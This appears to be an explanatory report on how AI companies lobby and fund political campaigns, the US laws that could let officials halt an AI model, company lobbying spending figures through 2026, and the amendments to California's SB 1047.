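# Lobbying, political spending and revolving doors in the AI industry

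## How companies influence government and how a government can stop an AI company

Lobbying is trying to persuade public officials to make, change or drop a decision, usually on behalf of someone who pays for it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) lobby much as drug makers and banks do. They and their investors also pay for election advertising and hire former government employees, and some of their own people take government jobs. Groups that want stricter AI rules use most of the same methods. Nearly all of this is legal in the United States, where most leading AI companies are based, and some of it leaves a public record.

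A halt order is a binding government instruction to a named company to stop training, releasing, serving or selling an AI model or chip. Such orders matter more for AI safety than most government decisions. A government might want to issue one if a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, turned out to help attackers break into power grids. Whether any official could and would issue the order would depend partly on laws and appointments that companies had tried to shape long before.

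### Lobbying reports and their gaps

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that lobby the federal government to register with Congress and report every quarter. The term "covered official" includes members of Congress and their staff, the White House, and the political leadership of the agencies. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a lobbyist is someone who contacts covered officials more than once for a paying client and spends at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. A company that employs a lobbyist must register once its lobbying costs more than $16,000 a quarter. An outside firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying.

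The quarterly report is due 20 days after the quarter ends. It gives an estimate of total spending, the subjects and bill numbers, the chambers of Congress and agencies that the lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists' names. New lobbyists must list any covered government post they held in the previous 20 years, so the reports also partly record the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts deal with. A company's total includes its payments to outside firms and the share of its trade-association dues spent on lobbying. The outside firms report the same fees, so adding the two sets of reports together counts those fees twice.

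Companies do not have to say on the form which side they took on a bill, which official they lobbied, or how much of the total they spent on each subject. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much a company like Amazon, which also lobbies on taxes, labour law and much else, spends on lobbying about AI.

Larger gaps come from the definitions. The House guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One spends 15 per cent of her time for the client on lobbying and speaks to officials, while the other spends 25 per cent and speaks to none. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm need not register, however much the client pays. A former official can stay off the register in the same way by working as an adviser who makes a few calls to the right officials. Most career civil servants are also not covered officials. A company can therefore talk as often as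 it likes with career staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, without making a lobbying contact.

Reported lobbying totals also leave out most advertising spending. A company that runs advertisements urging voters to call their representatives must count the cost of planning the campaign but not the media fees, which are often larger. The form does not require companies to list grants to think tanks. Research counts as lobbying only if it was prepared for use in contacts with officials, and a general grant to a policy institute would seldom meet that test. Each state sets its own rules for reporting lobbying of its legislature. However, some companies choose to calculate their federal totals using the tax code's definitions, which include state lobbying and appeals to the public. Under the guidance, they cannot subtract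 those items, so two companies with equal totals may have counted different activities.

Enforcement is slow. The congressional offices that collect the reports can only refer missing ones to the US attorney in Washington. GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted 3,566 referrals for quarterly reports from 2015 through 2024, and about 63 per cent of them were still pending in December 2024. Large AI companies do file, so any gaps in what they disclose are probably due more to the definitions than to missing reports.

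### Campaign gifts, super PACs and nonprofits

Election money follows separate rules, which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers for federal races. In 2010, the Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Citizens United v. FEC* that the government may not limit what corporations and unions spend on independent expenditures. The FEC's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* defines these as spending that expressly advocates the election or defeat of a clearly identified federal candidate and is not coordinated with the candidate or party. The majority reasoned that such spending does not corrupt candidates, because it is not coordinated with them. The decision left disclosure rules in place.

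Two months later, a federal appeals court ruled in SpeechNow.org v. FEC that the law may not cap what individuals give to a group that only makes independent expenditures. The court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to such a group. The FEC soon approved these committees, now called super PACs. According to the law firm Wiley's newsletter *FEC Permits Unlimited Contributions to Independent Expenditure-Only PACs*, they must register and name every donor of more than $200 a year, and they may not contribute to candidates or coordinate with them. Political Law Briefing's *Setting Up and Operating a Federal Super PAC* adds that corporations and unions may also give without limit.

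A donor with a view on AI policy can thus choose among three vehicles:

| Vehicle | Limit on the donor | What the money may do | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift to a federal candidate | $3,500 per person per election in 2025–2026; companies may not give from their own funds | Anything the campaign needs | Names of donors above $200 |
| Super PAC | None | Advertising for or against candidates, without coordination | Names of donors above $200, and prompt reports of large spending |
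| Social welfare nonprofit, or 501(c)(4) | None | Lobbying, advertising on issues, and some election work if politics is not its main activity | Total income once a year; usually no donors |

One person can give a candidate $3,500 per election, according to the reference site PolicyRisk, or $7,000 in a full cycle, because primary and general elections count separately. A super PAC must report spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours, and in the last 20 days before the vote it must report $1,000 or more within 24 hours, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy. Foreign nationals and federal contractors may not give to super PACs. The contractor ban covers AI developers with federal contracts, but their executives may still give their own money.

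Nonprofits can keep their donors secret by avoiding certain words in political advertisements. The news outlet NOTUS (2026) explained that a nonprofit may run an advertisement attacking a named candidate's record on AI. If the advertisement avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit generally has to disclose little more than the total amount it raised that year. Television and radio advertisements that run shortly before an election require some further reporting, but this seldom includes donors' names.

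Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI investors and executives, operates alongside an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI. NOTUS reported that the super PAC and its affiliates said they had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The super PACs' filings account for about $51 million from named donors, including $12.5 million each from Greg Brockman, president of the ChatGPT developer OpenAI, and his wife. The rest may be pledges or money that went to the nonprofit side, but it is impossible to tell which from the filings. Leading the Future also gave $5 million to Build American AI, a transfer that is visible because the money came from the super PAC. When a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the filings usually name the nonprofit but not the original donors.

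### Limits on people who change jobs

Federal law allows officials to leave for the companies they dealt with, but restricts what they may do there. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012) sets out the main rules for the executive branch. A former official may never represent a private party on a particular matter involving identified parties if he worked on it personally and substantially in office. If the matter was only under his official responsibility, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials also may not lobby their old department about anything during a one-year "cooling-off" period. According to the National Institutes of Health guide *One-Year Cooling Off Period for Senior Employees*, that rule covers posts on the government's top pay schedule and others with basic pay of at least 86.5 per cent of that schedule's second level. For cabinet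 secretaries, the period is two years and covers senior officials across the executive branch. In Congress, the period is one year for House members and senior staff and two years for senators, according to a Congressional Research Service report (2007).

These bans mostly restrict speaking to the government on someone else's behalf. A former official may usually join an AI company immediately, explain how her old office makes decisions, and suggest whom to call. The lifetime ban covers only matters with identified parties, such as a licence for one company. It does not cover a general rule on AI exports, so the official who drafted the rule may later represent a company on it once any cooling-off period has passed.

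A different statute, section 208 of the federal criminal code, applies to people who arrive from industry. It bars officials from taking part in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests, or those of a spouse, a minor child or a company with which they are negotiating for a job. An official with AI shares can sell them, stay out of the matter, or get a written waiver from the person who appointed him, on the ground that the interest is too small to affect his work. Section 208 does not cover the president or vice president. Under separate ethics rules, new officials must stay out of cases that involve an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part.

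A special government employee, a temporary official who normally may serve no more than 130 days a year, can keep an outside job or investment business while in office. Section 208 still applies, so waivers are especially important for these officials. Those who worked fewer than 60 days in their final year are exempt from the cooling-off period for senior officials.

### Legal routes to a halt

The United States stops AI products mainly with laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) complained that the country has no standard process for judging risky models and no proportionate remedy for them. The laws officials use instead differ greatly in how quickly they can be applied and how much they cover.

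Export controls are the fastest way for the US government to stop an AI company. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. It can tell a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a given export now needs a licence, without first writing a general rule. The requirement binds immediately (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). One reason the bureau can send such a letter is an unacceptable risk that the item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries, and it then presumes that it will refuse the licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*). Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told a House committee in July 2026 that these letters need no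 formal sign-off from the State, Defense or Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). In June 2026 one such letter led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to take two models offline worldwide within hours.

The legal reach of such a letter is less certain. A chip that leaves the country is plainly an export, but a person abroad who queries a model on an American server receives only an answer. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, casts doubt on whether this exchange "releases" any technology in the legal sense. The bureau itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, as the law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Export law also gives the government no obvious power over a company that trains a model in the United States and serves it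 only to Americans. Yet a company that thinks a letter is unlawful has few ways to challenge it, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual court review of agency action. The company can still claim that the bureau exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

A procurement ban blocks only a company's sales to the government. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, the secretary of defense or of a military service may exclude a supplier from sensitive defence systems. The secretary must find in writing that the step is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify committees of Congress. In December 2024 Congress dropped the requirements for a joint recommendation from two senior officials and the agreement of one of them, so the decision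 can now take days. A second statute also allows a ban but gives the company notice and 30 days to respond, though an agency may delay the notice in an urgent case. Neither ban stops a defence contractor from using the product in its other business, as Mayer Brown explained in *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

Consumer-protection law is slower and potentially broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose commissioners decide by majority vote, can order a company to end an unfair or deceptive practice. An unfair practice must cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. That test arguably covers a chatbot that harms its own users more clearly than it covers a model that helps a stranger attack a hospital. A contested case before the agency can last a year or more, but the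 FTC may meanwhile ask a federal court for a temporary order, which can take only days or weeks. A 2021 FTC settlement provides some precedent for acting against the model itself, since it required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures.

State attorneys general can ask a judge for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, under state laws on unfair business practices or public nuisance. An emergency injunction can come within days but normally lasts only until a fuller hearing, while a permanent one comes only with a settlement or at the end of the case. Companies can also seek an injunction to suspend a government order against them. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, after an inquiry that would probably take months.

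All these routes work best against a model that runs on its developer's own servers. Maldonado (2026) points out in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that no one can recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, after its release. A government that wants to stop such a model has to act before it is released.

### The political cost of a halt and the four stages of influence

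An official with the legal power to stop a leading AI company may prefer not to use it, because doing so could lose them votes, allies, time or career prospects. A halt carries some political risk even without lobbying. Maldonado describes customers who lost a working tool without warning in June 2026, and foreign governments that learned Washington could cut them off. Rozenshtein adds that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Campaign spending and lobbying can add to such risks or bring them to an official's attention. Failing to act is also politically risky if the danger proves real, and groups that favour stricter rules try to increase that risk.

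The industry can exert influence at four stages, beginning with whether a government has the legal power to stop a company. Suppose a state senator drafts a bill that would let the attorney general ask a court to block a dangerous model, and a trade association persuades the committee to replace the injunction with a fine. The bill passes, but the state still has no power under it to block a model. Preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the subject, can have the same result. Influence at this stage leaves the best record because federal lobbying reports name the bills.

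Companies can also influence who holds the power to stop them. For example, a bill might give that power to an independent safety board, but after months of lobbying the final text might give it to a trade minister whose main task is to sell the country's AI abroad. The minister would have the same legal power but less reason to use it. Appointing officials who are sympathetic to the industry can have a similar effect. The extreme case is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. However, a sympathetic official may just share the industry's honest view of the risks.

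At the third stage, the official decides whether using the power is worth the political risk. Claims about this stage are the hardest to prove. For example, an attorney general who plans to run for governor might have evidence that a model helps people make poisons. She might also have seen a super PAC spend $10 million the year before against a colleague in the next state who had sued an AI company. If she orders another study instead of acting, campaign filings would record the $10 million, but nothing would record her reason for waiting. She might have ordered the study anyway because the evidence was thin.

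At the last stage, lobbying can affect how long an order stays in force. Suppose a ministry takes a model offline until its engineers have tested a repair. The company asks 200 hospitals that use the model to call their members of parliament, and on the ninth day the minister accepts a written promise and lifts the order with the tests half done. If the engineers had found by then that the danger was never serious, lifting the order would have corrected a mistake. Distinguishing a concession to lobbying from a correction requires the technical evidence and the terms of the settlement, which governments and companies often keep private.

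## Federal lobbying by AI companies since 2023

In 2022 OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia had no federal lobbyists, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, Henshall (2024) reported in TIME. OpenAI hired its first in-house lobbyist in 2023, and by mid-2024 it also had 15 outside lobbyists, including the former senator Norm Coleman, according to *AI Lobby Expands*. Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbyists in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and began filing its own lobbying reports in early 2024.

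### Spending by company

The table shows each company's reported spending on federal lobbying, on all subjects, in millions of dollars. Anthropic's figures through early 2026 come from filings compiled by LegiList, and OpenAI's through 2025 come from Ithildin. Most of the others come from the news site Axios, beginning with its *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and from the annual totals in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. For Nvidia and the four largest companies, the figure for the first half of 2025 is the annual total minus the last two quarters. The combined figure for the third quarter of 2026 comes from POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) and is probably based on a different count from the rest of its row. A dash marks a period that these sources do not cover.

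| | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–June 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.20 | – |
| Anthropic | no own report | 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.97 | – |
| Nvidia | – | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.25 | – |
| *These three together* | – | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 7.5 (POGO) |
| Meta | over 10 | – | 14.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
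| Amazon | over 10 | – | 8.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 | – |
| Google | over 10 | – | 6.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 | – |
| Microsoft | over 10 | – | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz | – | – | 1.4 | 1.3 | – | – | – | – |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its biggest increases came during federal policy decisions that affected the company. Its spending rose from $360,000 to $920,000 in the second quarter of 2025, when Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws. Axios (2025) found that Anthropic had lobbied on the AI provisions of the budget bill that contained the ban. Its spending nearly doubled in early 2026, during a dispute with the Defense Department over how the military could use Claude. Nvidia tripled its spending in the third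 quarter of 2025, while the government was deciding which chips it could sell to China. Spending by Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic fell at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

Meta spent about three times as much on lobbying as Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Meta had spent more than four times as much in the first quarter, but that its lobbying covered subjects including privacy, encryption, cross-border data flows and children's online safety. AI developers also still spend little compared with older industries that depend on government. The eight largest US defence contractors spent $19.68 million in the second quarter of 2026, including $4.18 million by Lockheed Martin, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby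 Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

Growth rates can exaggerate how much the newer companies spend on lobbying. Food & Water Watch's *AI Giants Anthropic and Open AI Supercharged Lobbying Spending Under Trump* (2026) found that Anthropic's spending rose 494 per cent and OpenAI's 98.5 per cent from the five quarters before Donald Trump took office to the five after. But Anthropic had spent less than $800,000 in the earlier period, and the roughly $4.7 million it reported for the later one was less than Meta spent in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

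### One report, line by line

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists $1.97 million in lobbying spending for April through June, the quarter in which an export-control letter from the Commerce Department led the company to take two models offline. Anthony Cimino, one of the company's lobbyists, signed the report on 20 July, the deadline for filing.

Anthropic divided its lobbying into seven areas: computers, science, defence, health care, consumer safety, energy and labour. The $1.97 million covers all seven. The lists for computers and science are identical and include twelve numbered bills, the annual defence bill, the federal budget and broad topics such as "Artificial Intelligence Oversight".

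Export controls are the subject most closely connected to a halt because they were the legal basis for the June letter. Anthropic listed them separately and under the annual defence bill and two other bills. It also named the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that would have required licences to export the files of some of the most advanced models. The report does not show what Anthropic asked for. The company has publicly argued for tighter controls on chip sales to China, so it may have asked officials to strengthen one part of export law while seeking relief from another.

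Another entry combines defence procurement, "supply chain risk" and "acceptable use policy". Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was over these issues, and supply-chain law allows a secretary to exclude a company from defence systems. Anthropic also listed the renewal of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to fill orders for national defence. That law could help the government force a company to keep supplying a model rather than halt it. The broad entries on AI oversight and on "legislation, regulations and standards" could cover almost any proposed power over models. Most of the remaining entries, on health care, energy and jobs, have little to do with halting a model.

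Anthropic's lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. In its report for January through March, Anthropic (2026) listed only the first three. Commerce was added in the same quarter that it acted against the company. This fits Axios's account of a scramble to negotiate after the models went offline, but the form doesn't include dates or officials' names, and Anthropic may also have discussed chips with the department. The Defense Department is on neither list, although defence procurement was a subject in both quarters. Perhaps executives or lawyers who do not count as lobbyists handled those talks, or the company dealt with staff who are not covered officials.

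All seven lobbyists named in the report had worked in government, according to LegiList. Cimino had worked for the House Financial Services Committee. Benjamin Merkel was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and Justin Maturo had worked at the Defense Department and then for a House member until January 2026. The column for such posts is blank in the second-quarter report because lobbyists only have to disclose them when they are new.

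### Why the totals disagree

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 23 per cent from the second quarter and 61 per cent from a year earlier. Those percentages imply totals of about $6.1 million for the second quarter of 2026 and $4.7 million for the third quarter of 2025, but the companies' own reports add up to $4.42 million and $3.8 million respectively. The rise from the reported second-quarter total to $7.5 million would be about 70 per cent.

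The most likely explanation is that POGO added outside lobbying firms' reports to the companies' own. That would count the fees twice, since a company's own total should already include them. Other published totals seem to contain the same error. The Washington Examiner put Anthropic's spending at $1.1 million for the last quarter of 2025, while Anthropic reported $840,000. Legis1 adds $1.02 million from outside firms to $3.92 million that it attributes to Anthropic's in-house team. Ithildin adds three firms' fees to OpenAI's own total of $5.01 million to reach $6.95 million for late 2023 through 2025.

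Double counting explains the gap for 2025 fairly well. Anthropic's and OpenAI's outside fees came to roughly $400,000 a quarter, and Nvidia's would add to that. The gap for the second quarter of 2026 is about $1.7 million, so double counting could explain it only if outside fees had doubled in less than a year. That is possible, since Anthropic had hired more firms, but these figures cannot prove it. If the share of double counting stayed the same, the three companies' own reports for the third quarter would add up to about $5.4 million, which would still be an increase of about a fifth.

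Totals also depend on which parts of a company they include. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios gave $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One gave $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet. The difference is probably due to Alphabet's other companies, such as the driverless-car operator Waymo. For the first quarter, Axios gave $2.9 million for Google, while Issue One gave $4.1 million for Alphabet, a figure that Tech Oversight (2026) repeated. OpenAI's nonprofit arm has also filed separately, reporting $150,000 in the second quarter of 2025 on top of the company's $620,000. Companies also use different accounting rules. Anthropic used the lobbying act's definitions in its first-quarter report, while Nvidia used the tax code's, which also cover state lobbying.

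Issue One found that 11 companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million between January and June 2026, but the line under its headline gives the period as April to June. The longer period must be right, because Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) had already counted $20 million for the first quarter. The $41.8 million also counts some money twice, because the companies' totals already include the part of their trade association dues that pays for lobbying.

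Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gave the largest figure for 2025, using a different method. It found that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for work related to AI. Its reporters searched the firms' reports for terms such as "large language model", "GPU", "robotics" and "autonomous car", and added up the fees. If a client paid a firm $100,000 to work on taxes, trade and AI, the whole sum counted, so the total overstates what clients paid outside firms for AI work. The analysis also left out the companies' own reports, and so most of the cost of their in-house lobbyists. Adding its total to the companies' totals would again count outside fees twice.

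Bloomberg Government's later figures also do not fit the earlier ones. It called the $37.2 million that firms received in the last quarter of 2025 a record. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) put Bloomberg Government's count for the first quarter of 2026 at more than $53 million, up 36 per cent on a year before. That implies about $39 million in early 2025, which is more than the record. Late filings or a wider list of search terms could explain this, so comparing the $37.2 million with the $53 million would probably overstate the growth.

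Counting lobbyists instead of dollars avoids having to divide up fees. *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that more than 3,500 lobbyists reported working on AI at least once in 2025, nearly 170 per cent more than three years earlier. But someone who raised AI in a single meeting counts as much as someone who works on nothing else.

### What the companies say they want

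Lobbying reports omit a company's aims, which have to be found in public statements and journalism. Legis1 says Anthropic's agenda includes support for federal standards and regulatory frameworks on AI safety, including work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. Anthropic also opposed the 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI, which OpenAI and Google supported, according to the Washington Examiner. Anthropic argued that the need for rules was too urgent to wait for Congress.

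A safety standard would make it easier for an official to stop a model mainly if the law let a court block models that fail the standard. The official would then have a clearer reason to act and would probably face less political risk. Whether Anthropic's requests would help therefore depends on the enforcement terms the company supports.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He argued that the company was using fears about AI to obtain rules that would help its business, and that it was damaging start-ups. A safety rule can cost a small company more, relative to its income, than it costs a large developer that already does the required tests. That advantage would not show that Anthropic's safety concerns are insincere or that the rule is bad.

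OpenAI has also supported a government role in safety. *AI Lobby Expands* reports that in 2024 the company backed a Senate bill that would have authorised an AI Safety Institute to set national standards. The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, reports that OpenAI worked with the White House on an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order lets developers volunteer their models for a government cybersecurity evaluation of up to 30 days before release. Officials might find a dangerous ability at that stage, when a halt would disrupt fewer customers. If the developer refused to wait, they would still need another law to block the release.

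Henshall reported that many AI companies had publicly welcomed the prospect of regulation but tended to argue for permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings. Major AI companies also favour one federal standard over separate state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. The effect of a federal standard on halting AI models would depend on whether it included a power to stop a model and whether it removed such powers from the states.

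Issue One alleged that Meta had tried to insert legal immunity from claims about child safety and privacy into a Senate bill on children's online safety. Such immunity could have removed one way to obtain a halt, because state attorneys general would have had fewer grounds to ask a judge for an injunction. Some companies are mainly interested in other issues. Nvidia lobbied on chip exports, while Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, listed digital assets, tax and financial technology alongside AI. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI developers were also lobbying on antitrust by the third quarter of 2026.

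Some of the lobbying money supports regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that wants more accountability for AI companies, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO noted that some companies favour more oversight. Copyright owners also spend heavily. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and that the songwriters' and publishers' society ASCAP paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. But most of the money spent in favour of regulation concerns copyright, and a stronger copyright law would not let officials stop a model that helps attackers break into a power grid.

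### How far spending measures influence

Michael Beckel, who directs Issue One's work on money in politics, told Fortune (2026) that companies spend this money to try to buy access and have friends in Washington who will listen to them. A meeting lets a company make its case, but the official may still decide against it.

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* stated that the government had rewarded the big spenders by supporting data centres and allowing advanced chip sales to China again. Nvidia gained directly from the chip decision, yet it spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, less than a fifth of Meta's $26.29 million. When Axios wrote in July 2025 that Nvidia was winning major victories in Washington, the company had spent only $620,000 on lobbying in the previous quarter. The administration also wanted to speed up American AI development, so it might have made some of these decisions without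 any lobbying.

Anthropic's experience suggests the opposite. Except for Nvidia, it increased its spending faster than any other company in the table with figures back to 2024, yet it became the target of two federal actions in 2026. This is partly because companies lobby more when they are in trouble, so high spending may show that a company fears a government decision. Comparing totals with outcomes could even make lobbying look harmful to the company that pays for it. Lobbying might also have shortened a halt that it failed to prevent, and quarterly totals would not reflect that.

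The subjects and offices listed in a lobbying report are more useful than the amount spent for judging whether lobbying made a halt harder. They at least show that Anthropic's lobbyists were in touch with the Commerce Department during the quarter of the June letter. But these reports omit much of what companies do to win influence. Bloomberg Government found that the lobbying firm Forbes Tate advised TurbineOne, a defence AI company, on its AI messaging without registering to lobby for it, so the firm's fees stayed private. Executives can also approach the president directly or give their own money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. That is about five times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying from late 2023 through 2025.

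## The campaign against California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have let the state's attorney general ask a judge to stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI model. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill, SB 1047, on 7 February. Most of the large developers opposed it, Anthropic asked for major changes and then gave it guarded support, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The fight was over whether the legal power to halt a model would exist at all. It is unusually well documented. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill, and several of the companies' letters are public.

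### What the bill would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to "covered models". Until 2027 these were models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing power. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training the finished model further, created a new covered model if it took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar thresholds.

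The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

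Under SB 1047, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model, explaining how it would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted version and let the attorney general read the full one. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the model's training and switching off the model and any copies or modified versions the developer controlled. When shutting a model down, the developer had to consider whether this could disrupt critical infrastructure. The developer would decide whether to shut a model down unless a court ordered it to, and no official could trigger a shutdown directly. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had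 to be able to cut off customers who were using enough computing power to train a covered model.

A separate clause banned the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also banned using such a model inside the company for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. The attorney general could sue over any violation and ask for an injunction. If an auditor had found that a new model gave reliable help with making a nerve agent, and the company still planned to release it, the attorney general could have asked a judge for an emergency order, but would have had to persuade the judge that the risk was unreasonable. Two other clauses limited this power by making exceptions where federal law overrode the bill or where its safety duties strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

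### What changed between February and August

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was stricter in most respects. The table compares the provisions that affected a halt.

| | Introduced in February 2024 | Passed in August 2024 | Power to stop a developer before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting risky training | Banned if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | No ban on starting | Weaker |
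| Attorney general's lawsuit | Required, given reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law | Optional | Weaker |
| Injunctions | Only in response to harm or an imminent threat | No such condition | Stronger |
| Orders to shut down a model or delete it | Named in the text | Not named, but courts could grant injunctions and other suitable relief | Probably a little weaker |
| Largest fines | Possible without harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Weaker |
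| Expert body | A Frontier Model Division that advised the attorney general on violations | A board that approved regulations | Weaker |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 | Stronger |

The biggest concession was probably the removal of the ban on starting risky training. Under the final bill, a company could train a model that it expected to be dangerous, as long as it met the other duties and did not put the model to use, although the model could still be stolen. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which summarised the bill in June, no longer listed the ban among the duties, so the letters that companies sent in July and August cannot have caused its removal.

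The attorney general's duty to sue disappeared even earlier, in the version of 16 April. That change of a few words could have made a halt much riskier politically, because an attorney general who may choose whether to sue has to defend the decision as her own and can't tell angry donors and customers that the law left her no choice.

Legislators changed the fines in two steps. The February text allowed a fine of up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation, even if nobody was harmed. Between the June hearing and early August, legislators changed the basis to the cost of the computing power. The August amendments then allowed such a fine only if a violation, such as skipping safety tests, had caused harm or created an imminent threat.

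The bill's provisions on injunctions, by contrast, became stronger. The February bill allowed injunctions and deletion orders only in response to harm or an imminent threat. A separate paragraph allowed full shutdown orders without that condition, but by June the committee's summary applied the condition to all of these orders. The final text dropped it. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explained that a court could order a developer to change course before any critical harm had occurred. The August bill banned less and had weaker penalties than the February version, but it still contained a usable power to stop a release.

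### The opposition takes shape

The state Senate first passed the bill 32–1 in May. By the June hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The bill's sponsors were the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Assembly committee complained of widespread misconceptions about the bill and wrote that its requirements were "not onerous". It also denied that the bill created a state licensing regime.

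That denial was too strong for the version the committee was discussing. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division before it could release a covered model. Companies could reasonably have seen the certificate as close to a licence, although no official would have approved each release. The final bill required only a yearly audit and let a developer release a model without waiting for a certificate.

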